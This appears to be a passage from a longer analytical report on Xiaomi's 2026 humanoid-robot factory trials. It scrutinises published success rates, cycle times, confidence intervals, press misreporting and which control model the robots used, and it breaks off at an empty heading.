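Some of the largest gains came from giving general-purpose models better tools for measuring a scene and checking their movements. *HexaShell* gave GPT-6 Astra such tools, with no guidance for individual tasks, and reached 69.9%, about three times the model's score in the RoboDojo team's simpler set-up. Adding about a page of notes for each task outside the open group raised the score to 85.0%. HexaShell's developers ran both tests themselves, on the public test scenes.

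More chances to correct a mistake also help. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a system that saw one demonstration per task raised its success rate from 31.2% with 60 commands per attempt to 47.2% with 240. By contrast, Chen and colleagues saw many of the July models fail to line up a key and then make the inserting motion anyway.

In November, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reported in *PyRUA-REAL* that robot programs that AI agents wrote and improved through repeated trials scored 84.4%. Human experts scored 76.03%, but they had to work in real time. In *HexaShell*, the simulation pauses while the model computes. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that speed remains a problem on physical robots and that most benchmark tasks are unsolved.

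## The March 2026 trial at the nut-loading station

On 2 March 2026 Xiaomi announced that two of its humanoid robots had loaded nuts at a station in its car factory for three hours without a break. They loaded both sides correctly in 90.2% of cases and kept to the line's 76-second cycle. A production line keeps moving while a model computes the robot's next movement, whereas a simulator can pause.

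Guo and colleagues published Xiaomi-Robotics-1 four and a half months later. Xiaomi built the March control system around the older Xiaomi-Robotics-0, so the result is not evidence of how well the newer model works in a factory.

### What the robots did

The station is in the die-casting workshop, according to a company statement reported in Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*. Die casting forces molten metal into a mould, which lets Xiaomi make a large section of the car's floor as one piece. The nuts go into that casting so that bolts can be screwed into them.

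Xiaomi's English filings use two names for the part. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* calls it a "self-piercing nut", which would punch its own hole through sheet metal. The *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* calls it a "self-tapping threaded insert nut", which fits the other descriptions better. This kind of insert is usually a small metal sleeve with a thread on the outside. When a machine turns it, the thread cuts into the wall of a hole and anchors the sleeve there.

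The robots do not screw the nuts in. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*, a condensed version of the company's own technical post, describes the work in this order:

1. An automatic feeder supplies the nuts.
2. The robot picks one up.
3. The robot places it over a pin on a positioning fixture.
4. A slide table and automatic fastening equipment fix the nut into the floor.

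The robot therefore carries parts between machines that already do the rest of the work. Xiaomi's filings call this "loading", which is more accurate than the "installing" used in much of the coverage. Wilkins wrote in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* that the robots were applying lug nuts to a chassis, but lug nuts hold the wheels on, and these robots were loading nuts into a fixture.

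### Why the nut is hard to place

The nut has internal splines, ridges that have to line up with the pin before the nut can slide down. According to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026), the nut ends up at a different angle in the robot's hand each time, so one fixed movement will not work. The pin is also magnetic, and its pull can drag the nut out of line as the nut gets close.

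If the splines don't line up, the nut jams partway down. Xiaomi Tech also lists nuts that fit poorly on the pin or miss it. Pictures that Xiaomi released with the announcement show the robot succeeding, sometimes by putting the nut straight on and sometimes after having to turn it, shift it sideways or correct its position twice.

### What the 90.2% measures

Wilkins reports that the two robots in Xiaomi's video stand on opposite sides of the line. The success rate counts both sides together, so an attempt fails if one robot seats its nut but the other jams. Xiaomi's August filing confirms this, describing the 90.2% as the rate for "dual-side tasks" before a later rise to 98%.

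Xiaomi has not said how many attempts the robots made. As an illustration, suppose they made one every 76 seconds:

3 × 3,600 / 76 ≈ 142 attempts

A failure rate of 9.8% would then mean about 14 failures, or one every 13 minutes. This fits the published success rate, because 129 successes in 143 attempts rounds to 90.2%, and a 143rd attempt could have begun just before the three hours ended. But 46 successes in 51 attempts also rounds to 90.2%, and 76 seconds is the line's fastest pace, so there may have been fewer attempts and fewer failures.

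With 143 attempts, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 94%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because failures may cluster, for instance when the light changes or a batch of nuts is slightly off.

The rate for each side must be at least as high as the rate for both. If the two sides fail independently, and each has the same success rate p, then

p² = 0.902, so p ≈ 0.95

This is also only an illustration, and a fairly generous one. Each robot's success rate would be 90.2% if the two always failed together, and their average would be 95.1%, the maximum, if they never did. Xiaomi also doesn't say how many nuts each robot loaded per cycle. If each robot loaded two and failures were independent, the success rate per nut would be about 97.5%.

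Some of the coverage did not distinguish between success on one side and success on both. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026), drawing on a CNBC interview with Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, reported that the robots completed about 90% of their assigned work. If most failures affected only one side, they completed closer to 95% of it. The stricter both-sides figure is more useful to the factory, because a floor with one missing nut still needs attention.

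TechRepublic also included moving materials in the three-hour shift, but Xiaomi's figure covers only the nuts. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said the robots had started moving boxes. The announcement gave no success rate for that job.

The biggest gap in the published results is what happened after a failure. TechRepublic and eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* both point out that Xiaomi did not say how often people had to step in. Xiaomi describes the three hours as autonomous, which should mean that nobody steered the robots, but someone could still have stood by to pull jammed nuts off the pin. If the robots cleared the jams themselves, the trial was considerably more impressive than the percentage alone.

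### The 76-second cycle

Lu told CNBC that a new car comes off Xiaomi's line every 76 seconds, and that keeping up was the biggest challenge for the robots. A station that regularly takes longer holds up the stations after it. In the March filing, 76 seconds is the line's "fastest takt time". Takt time is the interval at which a line has to turn out each unit.

Meeting the 76-second cycle shows that the robots were fast enough for this line, but not how long they took. The slide table and fastening equipment may also use part of that time, leaving the robots less than 76 seconds.

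A person at the same station might finish early and wait for the next floor, so TechRepublic was wrong to conclude that the robots had to work at human speed or faster. Wilkins thought two people could undoubtedly do the job more quickly. He is probably right, but Xiaomi has not published a time or a success rate for people at this station.

Xiaomi also doesn't say whether the robots met the time limit on every attempt or only on the successful ones. A robot that keeps turning a stuck nut until it drops into place may succeed more often but exceed the time limit, so the success rate and cycle time are most informative when they describe the same attempts.

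### The control system

The trial centred on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, whose speed suits factory work. It takes 80 milliseconds to compute a sequence of movements on a consumer graphics card.

The model's technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, includes no factory test. Its two real-robot tasks were taking Lego apart, for which Xiaomi had collected 338 hours of demonstrations, and folding towels, for which it had collected 400. The factory robots used touch, which the published model does not take as input, so downloading Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would not give another laboratory the complete system from the trial.

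#### Touch

Cameras help least when the nut meets the pin, because the robot's fingers can block the view. Xiaomi addressed this with TacRefineNet, a network that corrects a grasp by touch. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-fingered hand with a grid of 99 pressure sensors on each fingertip. After the hand grasps an object, the network compares the pressure pattern with that of a good grasp and calculates how the wrist should move. The hand then opens, moves and grasps again, up to five times in the tests.

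Wang and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, on 15 plates, discs and rods, and then tested it on a real hand. The hand got within 10 mm and 10 degrees of a fixed target in 80.7% of trials with these objects, but within 5 mm and 5 degrees in only 26%. For discs, the shape closest to a nut, it met the stricter limit in 10% of trials. In its March filing, Xiaomi credits the network with "millimeter-level precision", although the average error was about 5 mm.

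This published version could hardly have done the factory job unchanged. A nut that is 5 mm off will miss a closely fitting pin. The test objects were also rigidly fixed, so they stayed in place when the hand opened, but a robot that opens its hand between the feeder and the pin will drop the nut. And the splines are inside the nut, where fingertips holding the outside presumably can't feel them. Xiaomi must have adapted the method, used it only for the grasp at the feeder, or relied on other parts of the system for the final alignment. It didn't specify which in its announcement.

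#### Practice

A VLA normally learns by copying demonstrations. Xiaomi added reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises the task and is rewarded for doing it well. The system used camera images, touch and joint positions to assess each attempt, and based the reward on that assessment. Accuracy matters because the robot would learn to jam nuts if the system mistook jammed nuts for correctly seated ones.

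Xiaomi Tech links to an earlier laboratory study for technical background. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a partly hidden slot. They began with 20 demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised while a person watched and took over with a hand controller when the robot was about to make a mistake. Software turned each correction into a short phrase, such as "move to the right", so the model could learn both the better movement and what the phrase meant.

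After 101 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded every time at each of the three tasks, but it completed a series of 12 operations only half the time. If each operation is equally hard, its success rate was about 94% per operation. A robot can therefore get a perfect score in a short test and still fail often enough to matter over a shift.

Jin and colleagues' study makes it plausible that practice helped with the nuts, which need similar precision. But Xiaomi hasn't published factory results for the VLA without reinforcement learning or without touch, so outsiders can't tell how much either contributed.

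#### Balance

Wilkins notes that the robots worked on two legs. Reaching out with an arm shifts a standing robot's weight, so Xiaomi combined two methods to keep the robots steady. One takes less than a millisecond to calculate how to move the whole body, putting balance first, then safety, then the task. The other is a controller that learned in simulation to recover from random disturbances.

A robot bolted to the floor would not need any of this. Xiaomi argues for legs on the grounds that the same robot can work at many stations, but a trial at one station cannot test that.

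### Interns on the production line

Lu told CNBC that the robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". Lei had already used the comparison when he announced the trial, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* (Ma, 2026). Xiaomi's March filing similarly describes the run as a "demonstration" and a first step towards wider use.

*Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) translates a post in which Lei wrote that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures in exchange for one success, while a factory needs all 10,000 tasks to go right. He also admitted that the robots still looked a bit "clumsy".

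At 76 seconds each, 10,000 cycles take almost nine days of continuous work. At the March success rate, about 980 would fail. The robots would need a success rate of about 99.993% to have even a 50% chance of completing all 10,000 without a failure. Lei's standard is stricter than a real line needs if workers can catch and fix the occasional bad nut, but at the March rate they would have to deal with a failure every 13 minutes.

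Lei nevertheless predicted that large numbers of humanoids would be working in Xiaomi's factories within five years. Xiaomi Tech says the pace of work, the success rate, whole-body coordination and the efficiency of the hands have to improve first. In March the company was also running trials at two more stations, one for moving boxes and one for fitting the car's front badge.

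## The July 2026 factory figures and the "almost as well as a human" headline

On 14 July 2026 Xiaomi announced that its humanoid robots were loading nuts correctly 98% of the time, up from 90.2% in March, and that people doing the same job were only one percentage point better. The drop in failures since March is credible. The comparison with people is much less credible, because Xiaomi has not published the human results or explained how it measured them. The comparison also covers only one station. At two new jobs announced the same day, the robots failed about 10% of the time.

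### From Xiaomi's statement to the headline

The Chinese news site Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) quoted Xiaomi's original wording that afternoon in *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026). Xiaomi said that a quarter's work had brought the success rate on both sides of the station to 98%, and that, compared with the pass rate of manual work (人工作业合格率), the robots were 1% short of becoming permanent staff. Xiaomi was continuing a joke from March, when Lei Jun had called the robots interns. As Ifeng Tech summarised it, his own post on 14 July gave the two success rates but did not compare the robots with people.

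TechNode, citing the Chinese news site Jiemian, translated the phrase as "human workers' qualification rate", which readers could easily mistake for the share of workers qualified to do the job. Clubic avoided this ambiguity by writing that the robot was one point below a human operator's performance on the same task. But its headline described a robot that works almost as well as a human in a factory, without mentioning the task.

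Some outlets went further. Qué!'s *El robot humanoide de Xiaomi ya trabaja a tiempo completo* (2026) said in its headline that the robot was already working full time, and added that its days as an intern were over. Xiaomi's statement had put the robots just short of that point. Parolari (2026) was more careful, writing in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* for Gizmodo en Español that the robot does not build a car by itself every 76 seconds and that Xiaomi has not replaced its workers.

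The oddest headline, in Chinese, was on *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」* (2026) by 钟钧渤 of IT168, which applied the near-human success rate to the flexible parts. Those parts were in one of the new jobs. The success rate there was 90%, and Xiaomi gave no human figure for that job.

### What the human figure measures

In quality control, 合格率 is the share of work that passes inspection, so the human figure is probably the share of car floors, or of nuts, that passed after people did the loading. Xiaomi has not said which, or how many people and attempts the figure covers.

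The statement also does not contain the number 99%, which comes from adding one percentage point to the robots' 98%. In 钟's article, 99% appears only in an AI-generated summary at the top, and the text below gives only the one-point gap.

It matters what Xiaomi counted. The robots' 98% requires both sides of the station to go right. Suppose the human 99% is a rate for each side separately, and that failures on the two sides are independent. People would then get both sides right

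0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%

of the time, and the robots would already have caught up.

The timing of the inspection could also change the comparison. A worker who sees a crooked nut can turn it until it drops into place, and the floor then passes inspection. If the inspection comes after such corrections, people's success rate on the first try is below 99%. If Xiaomi's count of robot successes includes attempts that a person corrected, the robots' unaided rate is below 98%.

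It's also possible that 99% is a target rather than a measurement, since Xiaomi presented it as the mark the robots must reach to become permanent. *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, a planning template on the Beijing city government's website, uses the same number. Its sample entry is for a humanoid that plugs test connectors into battery packs, with a required success rate of at least 99% and a limit of 15 seconds per operation. The match may be a coincidence, but 99% is a natural pass mark.

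### What one percentage point means on the line

At the line's fastest pace, one car every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles. The published rates would give these results:

| | Failures per 100 cycles | Failures in eight hours | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, March | 9.8 | 37 | 13 minutes |
| Robots, July | 2 | 8 | 63 minutes |
| People, if 99% is right | 1 | 4 | 127 minutes |

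The robots therefore fail twice as often as people, although "almost as well" is a fair description of their success rate. Xiaomi delivered 104,199 cars in the second quarter, according to its August results announcement. If robots had loaded the nuts for all of those cars at the July rate, about 2,100 floors would have needed attention, compared with about 1,000 if people had done the work.

Xiaomi gave the July success rates without decimals, and rounding matters when failures are this rare. The robots' 98% could be anywhere from 97.5% to 98.5%, and the human rate of 99% could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%. Depending on the rounding, the robots might fail about as often as people or up to five times as often.

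Chance adds more uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 98% and 99%, at the usual 95% level, Xiaomi would need this many attempts by the robots, and as many by people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

That is about 49 hours of work for each, or six full shifts. Xiaomi could collect this much data in its own factory in just over a week, and may have done so. If it instead repeated the three-hour run from March, 139 successes in 142 attempts would round to 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94% to 99%. With that result, the robots could be as good as people or could fail six times as often.

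eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) argues that a production line can't afford a robot that occasionally gets the job wrong. But if the human figure is right, this line already copes with people who occasionally get it wrong. Neither the robots nor people would meet Lei's standard of 10,000 successes in 10,000 tasks, since the robots would fail about 200 and people about 100.

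The consequences of a failure are therefore as important as how often it happens. A nut that a sensor catches before the fastening machine starts might cause a delay of a few seconds, while one that jams on the pin could stop the line. Xiaomi has not said how many of its robots' failures are of each kind, or whether people fail in the same ways.

### The improvement since March

The comparison between the robots' own two results is much stronger. Both rates cover the two sides of the same station. Failures fell from 9.8 to 2 per hundred attempts, nearly a fivefold drop. Allowing for rounding, the drop was between fourfold and six-and-a-half-fold.

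Confirming a drop this large doesn't take thousands of attempts. Even if each rate came from a single three-hour run at full pace, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be about 2 to 13 percentage points, so random variation between attempts would be an unlikely explanation.

The possibility that Xiaomi chose a good run is harder to rule out. The March rate came from one continuous run, but Xiaomi doesn't say what period the July rate covers, so it could be an average over several weeks or the result of the best afternoon.

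The job was also demanding, because the nut has to line up closely with a magnetic pin. Bada (2026), in *Xiaomi assure que son robot humanoïde est presque aussi adroit qu'un ouvrier* for the French site 01net, writes that rival companies hold most of their demonstrations at specially adapted workstations, while Xiaomi says its robots work in real conditions. Bada adds that outsiders cannot verify this claim, and that every figure comes from Xiaomi's publicity.

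Xiaomi repeated the success rates to its investors in the August announcement, where a false figure would be riskier than in a social media post. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the interim results in that document under a standard for financial information, so its review gives no assurance about the robots' success rates. The announcement's passage on the factory leaves out the comparison with people.

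The robots took longer than four months to get this good. Xiaomi started its humanoid project in 2021 and began validation work on the production line in 2025, as 钟 reported in *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频* (2026). Bada's article presents four months as the time the robots needed to learn the job, but that period covers only the improvement from 90.2% to 98%. Another factory teaching its robots a similar job would probably need to allow more than four months, at least the first time.

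### Sorting console panels

One of the new jobs is sorting the side panels of the centre console, the unit between the front seats. This is done in the logistics area of the final assembly workshop, where workers and machines prepare parts for the line. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026) describes the job in the most detail.

The factory's computer system tells the robot which panel to fetch and which slot it belongs in, so the robot doesn't have to read a paper list. It takes the panel out of a bin, turns to a rack on wheels and slides the panel into the slot. When a panel lies at the far side of the bin, the robot leans in and rests one hand on the edge to keep its balance.

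The panels are large, irregular and mostly not rigid. Parolari points out that a panel can change shape as the robot lifts it, and that a corner may catch on the bin. Their size also makes them harder to place. If the hand holds a 60 cm panel at an angle two degrees off, for example, the far end is off by about 2 cm. The robot therefore adjusts the panel in its hand before trying to put it away.

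According to 辛, if the panel won't go in, the robot feels the resistance, shifts its position slightly and tries again. This is useful because repeating the same movement would probably jam the panel in the same place. The 90% success rate presumably includes panels that went in only after a retry, so the first-attempt rate would be lower.

In sorting, unlike in nut loading, the robot can put a panel in the wrong slot. A dropped panel is easy to notice, but a misplaced one might go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car. Xiaomi presumably counts both as failures, but it gives no breakdown. Mix-ups may be rare because the computer system supplies the slot number.

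#### The uncut film

Lei published an uncut video of the robot sorting panels. Ifeng Tech reports that he said the hardest thing about putting robots in a factory is getting them to handle large, irregular, flexible parts reliably for long periods.

Press accounts differ on the film's length, with 辛 giving 15 minutes and Bada 45, so there may be two versions. Bada also cites the film as the basis for the claim that the robot handles nuts almost as well as a worker, but the film shows panel sorting, which is no evidence of how well the robot handles nuts.

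The film isn't much evidence for the 90% either. If each car needs a left and a right panel, the robot would have to sort one every 38 seconds to keep up with the whole line, or about 24 in 15 minutes. With 22 successes in 24 attempts, the confidence interval for the success rate would be 74% to 98%. The film is better evidence that the robot can keep working without someone resetting it between panels.

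#### Whether it was a first

TechNode reports that this was the first time any humanoid had worked continuously for a long period on flexible parts in a car factory. The Chinese wording is less clear. 钛媒体 writes only that the work was a first in a car factory, while 钟 makes the much smaller claim that it was a first for Xiaomi's robots. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* repeated the broader claim and said it would be useful if independently substantiated.

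Two weeks earlier, the American company Figure had shown its Figure 03 robot sorting complex parts in a BMW factory. 辛 describes Xiaomi as the only other company to have managed a job of that difficulty in a real factory. *小米人形机器人“实习”四个月* (2026), a NetEase article, makes this claim in the same words, so the claim probably came from Xiaomi's press material.

Fifteen minutes is a short time in a factory. Bada mentions that Figure's robots have worked in logistics for more than 20 hours at a stretch, and that the Chinese company AgiBot claims 64 hours on a tablet assembly line. Those jobs involved different parts, so they don't disprove Xiaomi's claim about flexible parts.

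### Folding empty bins

The other new job is folding the empty bins that carry parts around the factory, so that they take up less room on the way back. Two robots share the job. One sets a bin down in front of the other, which folds it, and the factory's computer system sends each robot updates on what the other is doing. A short video that Lei shared on 29 July shows the end of the process. A white robot folds a bin and pushes it aside, and the camera then turns to a black robot nearby, which makes a V sign.

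辛 notes that public examples of humanoids coordinating like this in a factory are rare. The hand-over adds a way to fail, because a bin is harder for the second robot to fold if the first puts it down crookedly. Xiaomi does not say whether its 90% figure covers both robots' work or only the folding. If it covers both, and the robots are equally reliable, each succeeds about 95% of the time.

Xiaomi gave no human success rate for folding bins or sorting panels in either the July or the August announcement, so nobody can tell from published figures how close the robots are to people at either job. People would probably do much better than 90%, since few warehouse workers fail on one box in ten. Clubic reported the 90% figure for flexible parts directly below the headline about working almost as well as a human.

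The new jobs do count in Xiaomi's favour, because they show that its humanoids can do more than load one kind of nut, as they were doing in March. By July they were working at two quite different stations, though with a failure rate that the nut-loading robots had already reached in March. Xiaomi has not said how much engineering each new station took, which would largely determine whether a general-purpose robot is worth having.

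Xiaomi's July figures don't include the front-badge station, where ChinaEVHome reported a trial in March. That trial may have needed more time, but companies also tend to publish their better results first.

### Missing details

In *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, written for the trade site All About Industries, Christa noted that Xiaomi had not said how many cycles it counted, what qualified as an error, or whether people had stepped in or redone any of the work. Humanoid.guide listed several more omissions, including the cycle time, the number of parts and the share of time the robots were available for work.

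Speed may matter most for the nuts. Xiaomi said the robots kept to the 76-second cycle in March, but gave no cycle time with the 98% figure. The robots could have become more reliable partly by taking longer, since more time allows more attempts to line up the nut. Bada and Parolari both put the 76 seconds alongside the 98%, so readers could easily assume the robots achieved both at once. They may well have, because the station is on a working line, but Xiaomi has not confirmed it.

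Human intervention could make a bigger difference to the cost. Suppose two robots both succeed 98% of the time, but one clears its own failures and the other waits for someone to pull the nut off the pin. A factory could leave the first alone for most of a shift, but it would need to keep a person near the second, and that person could load the nuts instead of the robot. Parolari writes that human intervention is still necessary, but Xiaomi has not published how often it happens.

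Xiaomi probably has this information. In March, according to TechNode, Lei said the mean time between failures was steadily improving, so the company was evidently measuring it. Publishing the July figure for this measure, along with the number of attempts, would answer many of the open questions without revealing how the robots work.

### Which model controlled the robots

The nut-loading robots most likely run Xiaomi-Robotics-0 or a system developed from it. Lei named that model in March, but his July post and Xiaomi's statement, as the press reported them, don't name a model. 钟 attributed the improvement to better perception, control and decision-making and to data that the robots gathered on the line, which sounds like further work on the same system.

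Nothing Xiaomi published up to August links the factory results to Xiaomi-Robotics-1. If that model had produced the 98% result, the technical report that Guo and colleagues published two days later would have been an obvious place to mention it.

The difference in hardware supports the same conclusion. The factory robots are humanoids, and 辛 describes them as using dexterous, fingered hands, whereas Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained mostly on data from handheld grippers and from wheeled or stationary robots. Xiaomi would have had to adapt the new model considerably before it could control the factory robots.

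Xiaomi could still have tried an early version of the new model in the factory before publishing it, as large companies often use models internally for months before release. The question is more open for panel sorting and bin folding, because Xiaomi didn't name the model used for those jobs, and it could be an entirely different one.

The August results announcement does not state whether Xiaomi-Robotics-1 controlled the factory robots. An investor reading quickly could easily think it did, because the announcement describes the model's launch, then its rank on RoboCasa365, and then the factory results, all within a few lines.

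It is also unclear which robot worked in the factory. Clubic and Bada call it CyberOne, and Bada gives the height and weight of the machine Xiaomi showed in 2022. According to Humanoid.guide, Xiaomi did not name the robot in July. On 19 August, Xiaomi unveiled a new generation at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, and eWeek reports that this robot had trained in the car factory for about four months. The dimensions of the 2022 machine may therefore be little help in judging what the factory robot can do.

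### How press accounts joined the model and the factory

Neither Clubic's opening paragraphs nor Parolari's account of the nut station names a model. A short summary attached to Clubic's article credits a combination of vision and touch, and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi described these as parts of its system in March, so the summary fits the older model better than the new one. Clubic's opening also separates the three-hour run at 90.2% from the later 98%, but it wrongly says that the robot tightens the nuts. Parolari correctly explains that other machinery does this.

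iXBT, a Russian technology site, introduced a different error. Jin (2026), in *Роботы Xiaomi уже приблизились по возможностям к людям на производстве*, wrote that the robots were ready for large-scale deployment and succeeded more than 90% of the time at the two new jobs. Both statements are in *雷军晒小米机器人工作视频* (2026), an article by the Chinese site 快科技 (Mydrivers), which Jin cites as the source. Xiaomi had given the rate as 90%, and had described the robots as still short of the mark for permanent work. Jin's version also turns the nut-loading station into machines for cutting nuts. The only reference to a model is a remark that the developers are still refining the one that controls the robots, with no name given.

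All About Industries drew the strongest connection between the model and the factory. Christa carefully listed what Xiaomi had left out, then described Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as trained on 100,000 hours of "operational data" and concluded that Xiaomi relies heavily on feeding data from its own production back into its robots.

The conclusion about production data may be true of the factory system, which learned partly by practising, but it doesn't follow from the publication of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose 100,000 hours of data came from people using handheld grippers. Guo and colleagues do not report using any data from the humanoids in the car plant. The conclusion also depends on the word "operational", which might be the translator's, since All About Industries labels the English article as an AI translation.

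By late August, eWeek was linking the humanoids to perception, reinforcement learning and models "such as Xiaomi-Robotics-0", and mentioning Xiaomi-Robotics-1 separately as another model the company had developed. At the Beijing conference, the new humanoid handed out flowers and shook hands with visitors. Xiaomi said a large model was controlling its movements, but eWeek did not name the model.

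## The eight-hour shift shown in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Xiaomi announced that two of its humanoid robots had sorted console panels in its car factory for eight hours, their first attempt at a full shift. The company says they met the station's demand and needed no human help. It did not publish how many panels they sorted or how many they got wrong, or say that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 controlled the robots.

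### Eight hours at the sorting station

The robots did the job Xiaomi had introduced in July with a 90% success rate, taking soft side panels out of bins and sliding them into narrow slots in a rack. The station is in the final assembly workshop, according to Ifeng Tech's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业* (2026).

The fullest account is *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The article is admiring but also describes mistakes. When a panel stuck in its slot, the robot changed the angle of its wrist, pulled the panel back slightly and tried again. QbitAI contrasts this with a conventional robot arm, which would report an error and stop until somebody reset it. When a panel fell, a nearby wheeled robot left its own work and cleared it away. Maxam describes a wheeled helper with a humanoid upper body, presumably the same machine.

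Driverless carts brought the parts and took them away. Because the robots were connected to the factory's production software, a full cart left and an empty one replaced it without anyone scanning a code or pressing a button.

Lei Jun told a business summit in Shenzhen on 17 November that the robots had recharged themselves twice during the shift, according to 综业网's *雷军：小米机器人已完成连续8小时作业* (2026). Maxam cites a blog post that puts the charges at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes into the shift. QbitAI writes that when one robot ran low, it went to the charger while the other covered for it. The station therefore kept going for eight hours, although the individual robots stopped to charge. The nut-loading run in March lasted three hours, about as long as the robots worked in November before the first charge, so it may have run on a single battery charge.

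### How many panels they may have sorted

According to Maxam, Electrek, an American site that covers electric vehicles, pointed out that Xiaomi didn't give the number of parts or the success rate for the shift. IT Home's *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026) relays Xiaomi's statement that the robots met the station's demand for the full day, which is the closest thing to a production figure.

At its fastest pace, the line can handle about 379 cars in eight hours. If each car needs a left and a right panel, the two robots would have to place 758 panels, with each robot placing one every 76 seconds. While one was charging, the other would have to work twice as fast or catch up later.

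"Full day" probably means one shift. Xiaomi delivered an average of about 1,145 cars a day in the second quarter, three times what one line can build in eight hours at that pace. The real number of panels could also be well below 758 if the line was running slowly or the station supplied only some of the cars.

At July's success rate, 758 attempts would include about 76 failures, or about one every six minutes. If nobody stepped in, either the robots had become much more reliable since July or they and their wheeled helper dealt with frequent mistakes, but Xiaomi has not said which.

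### What a full shift adds to a success rate

A long run shows how well robots recover from failures, which a success rate does not measure. Even robots that fail one time in ten could work all day if they can clear up each failure themselves and the production line has time for it. A full shift also tests whether the batteries, motors and balance hold up.

Suppose that a share q of the panels ends up needing a person. The chance of sorting N panels without help is then

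(1 − q)^N

With 758 panels, the robots would have a 50% chance of finishing the shift without help only if q were about 0.09%, or one panel in 1,100. If one panel in ten went wrong at first, they would have to correct about 99% of those mistakes themselves. That would be a considerable achievement, and July's 90% figure was not evidence that they could do it.

One shift is a small sample. Even with no interventions in eight hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from zero to nearly four per shift. The result would also be weaker evidence if Xiaomi had picked its best day. Robots that need help twice a shift on average would complete about 14% of shifts without any, and would have a 77% chance of at least one such shift in ten. Lei's post, as 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业* (2026) relays it, says this was the first time the robots had attempted eight hours of stable work. If that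 is literally true, there were no earlier failed attempts for Xiaomi to hide, which counts in its favour.

The robot can also run without interruption and still make errors that would lower its success rate, because putting a panel in the wrong slot does not stop it.

After the March trial, eWEEK wanted basic facts that would show whether it was more than a showcase, such as how long each shift lasted, how many cycles the robots finished and how they handled misaligned parts. In November, Xiaomi gave the shift length and partly showed how the robots deal with stuck panels, but it still did not say how many cycles they finished.

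中财网 reported Lei's post alongside a securities analyst's prediction that the humanoid robot industry was nearing a turning point. Xiaomi was more modest, calling the run an initial validation of the robots' ability to work on a production line.

### Doubts about how autonomous it was

Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reported doubts about how autonomous the robots in Xiaomi's video were. Xiaomi does not appear to have answered these doubts publicly.

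The video does not establish whether people helped the robots. QbitAI says it plays at 10 to 100 times normal speed. At 100 times, a 76-second cycle lasts about three quarters of a second, and someone who reached in for ten seconds to free a panel would be visible for a tenth of a second. The video also would not show anyone steering a robot from another room.

QbitAI reports that a safety worker stood by throughout and never had to step in. If so, nobody freed panels by hand, but someone could still have controlled the robots remotely. Xiaomi used remote control and human takeovers to collect training data for a separate trial in staff apartments. This is common practice in robotics and isn't evidence that anyone steered the factory robots.

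Xiaomi's claim is plausible. In July the robots could already place about nine panels in ten, and 辛 described them detecting resistance and trying again. The new run mostly required them to keep this up for longer and recover from more kinds of mistake. A log of every stop and takeover, or a few hours of footage at normal speed, would be much better evidence than a sped-up film.

### Which robot did the work

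The factory robots were most likely the new CyberOne, which Xiaomi unveiled on 19 August. Ifeng Tech calls them the new generation, and Long (2026) names the model as CyberOne 02 in *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc*, citing the Chinese outlets The Paper and 21 Jingji. When Xiaomi unveiled the new CyberOne, eWeek reported that it had also trained in the car factory.

The new CyberOne is about 1.70 m tall and weighs 66 kg. It has 66 degrees of freedom (independent directions in which its joints can move), half of them in the hands. eWeek describes a deliberately industrial design, with a light-grey body and a matte-silver head like a helmet.

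It is less clear what the robots used to hold the panels. In October Xiaomi showed a new hand with 21 degrees of freedom, which QbitAI says the company designed around the movements of assembly workers. For the hand's training data, Xiaomi analysed 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures from 16 sections of the assembly workshop. Two such hands would have 42 degrees of freedom, more than half of CyberOne's 66. The October hand is therefore probably not the one Xiaomi showed in August, unless the company counts degrees of freedom differently.

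QbitAI also mentions suction cups slipping during the shift, although elsewhere it describes the robots holding panels in their hands. A suction cup can lift a smooth panel without fingers, so if the robots relied on suction cups, the shift would show little about their dexterity. Lei wrote on Weibo that a humanoid can adapt to more jobs without hardware changes, but a special gripper for panels would be a hardware change.

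### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in the apartments

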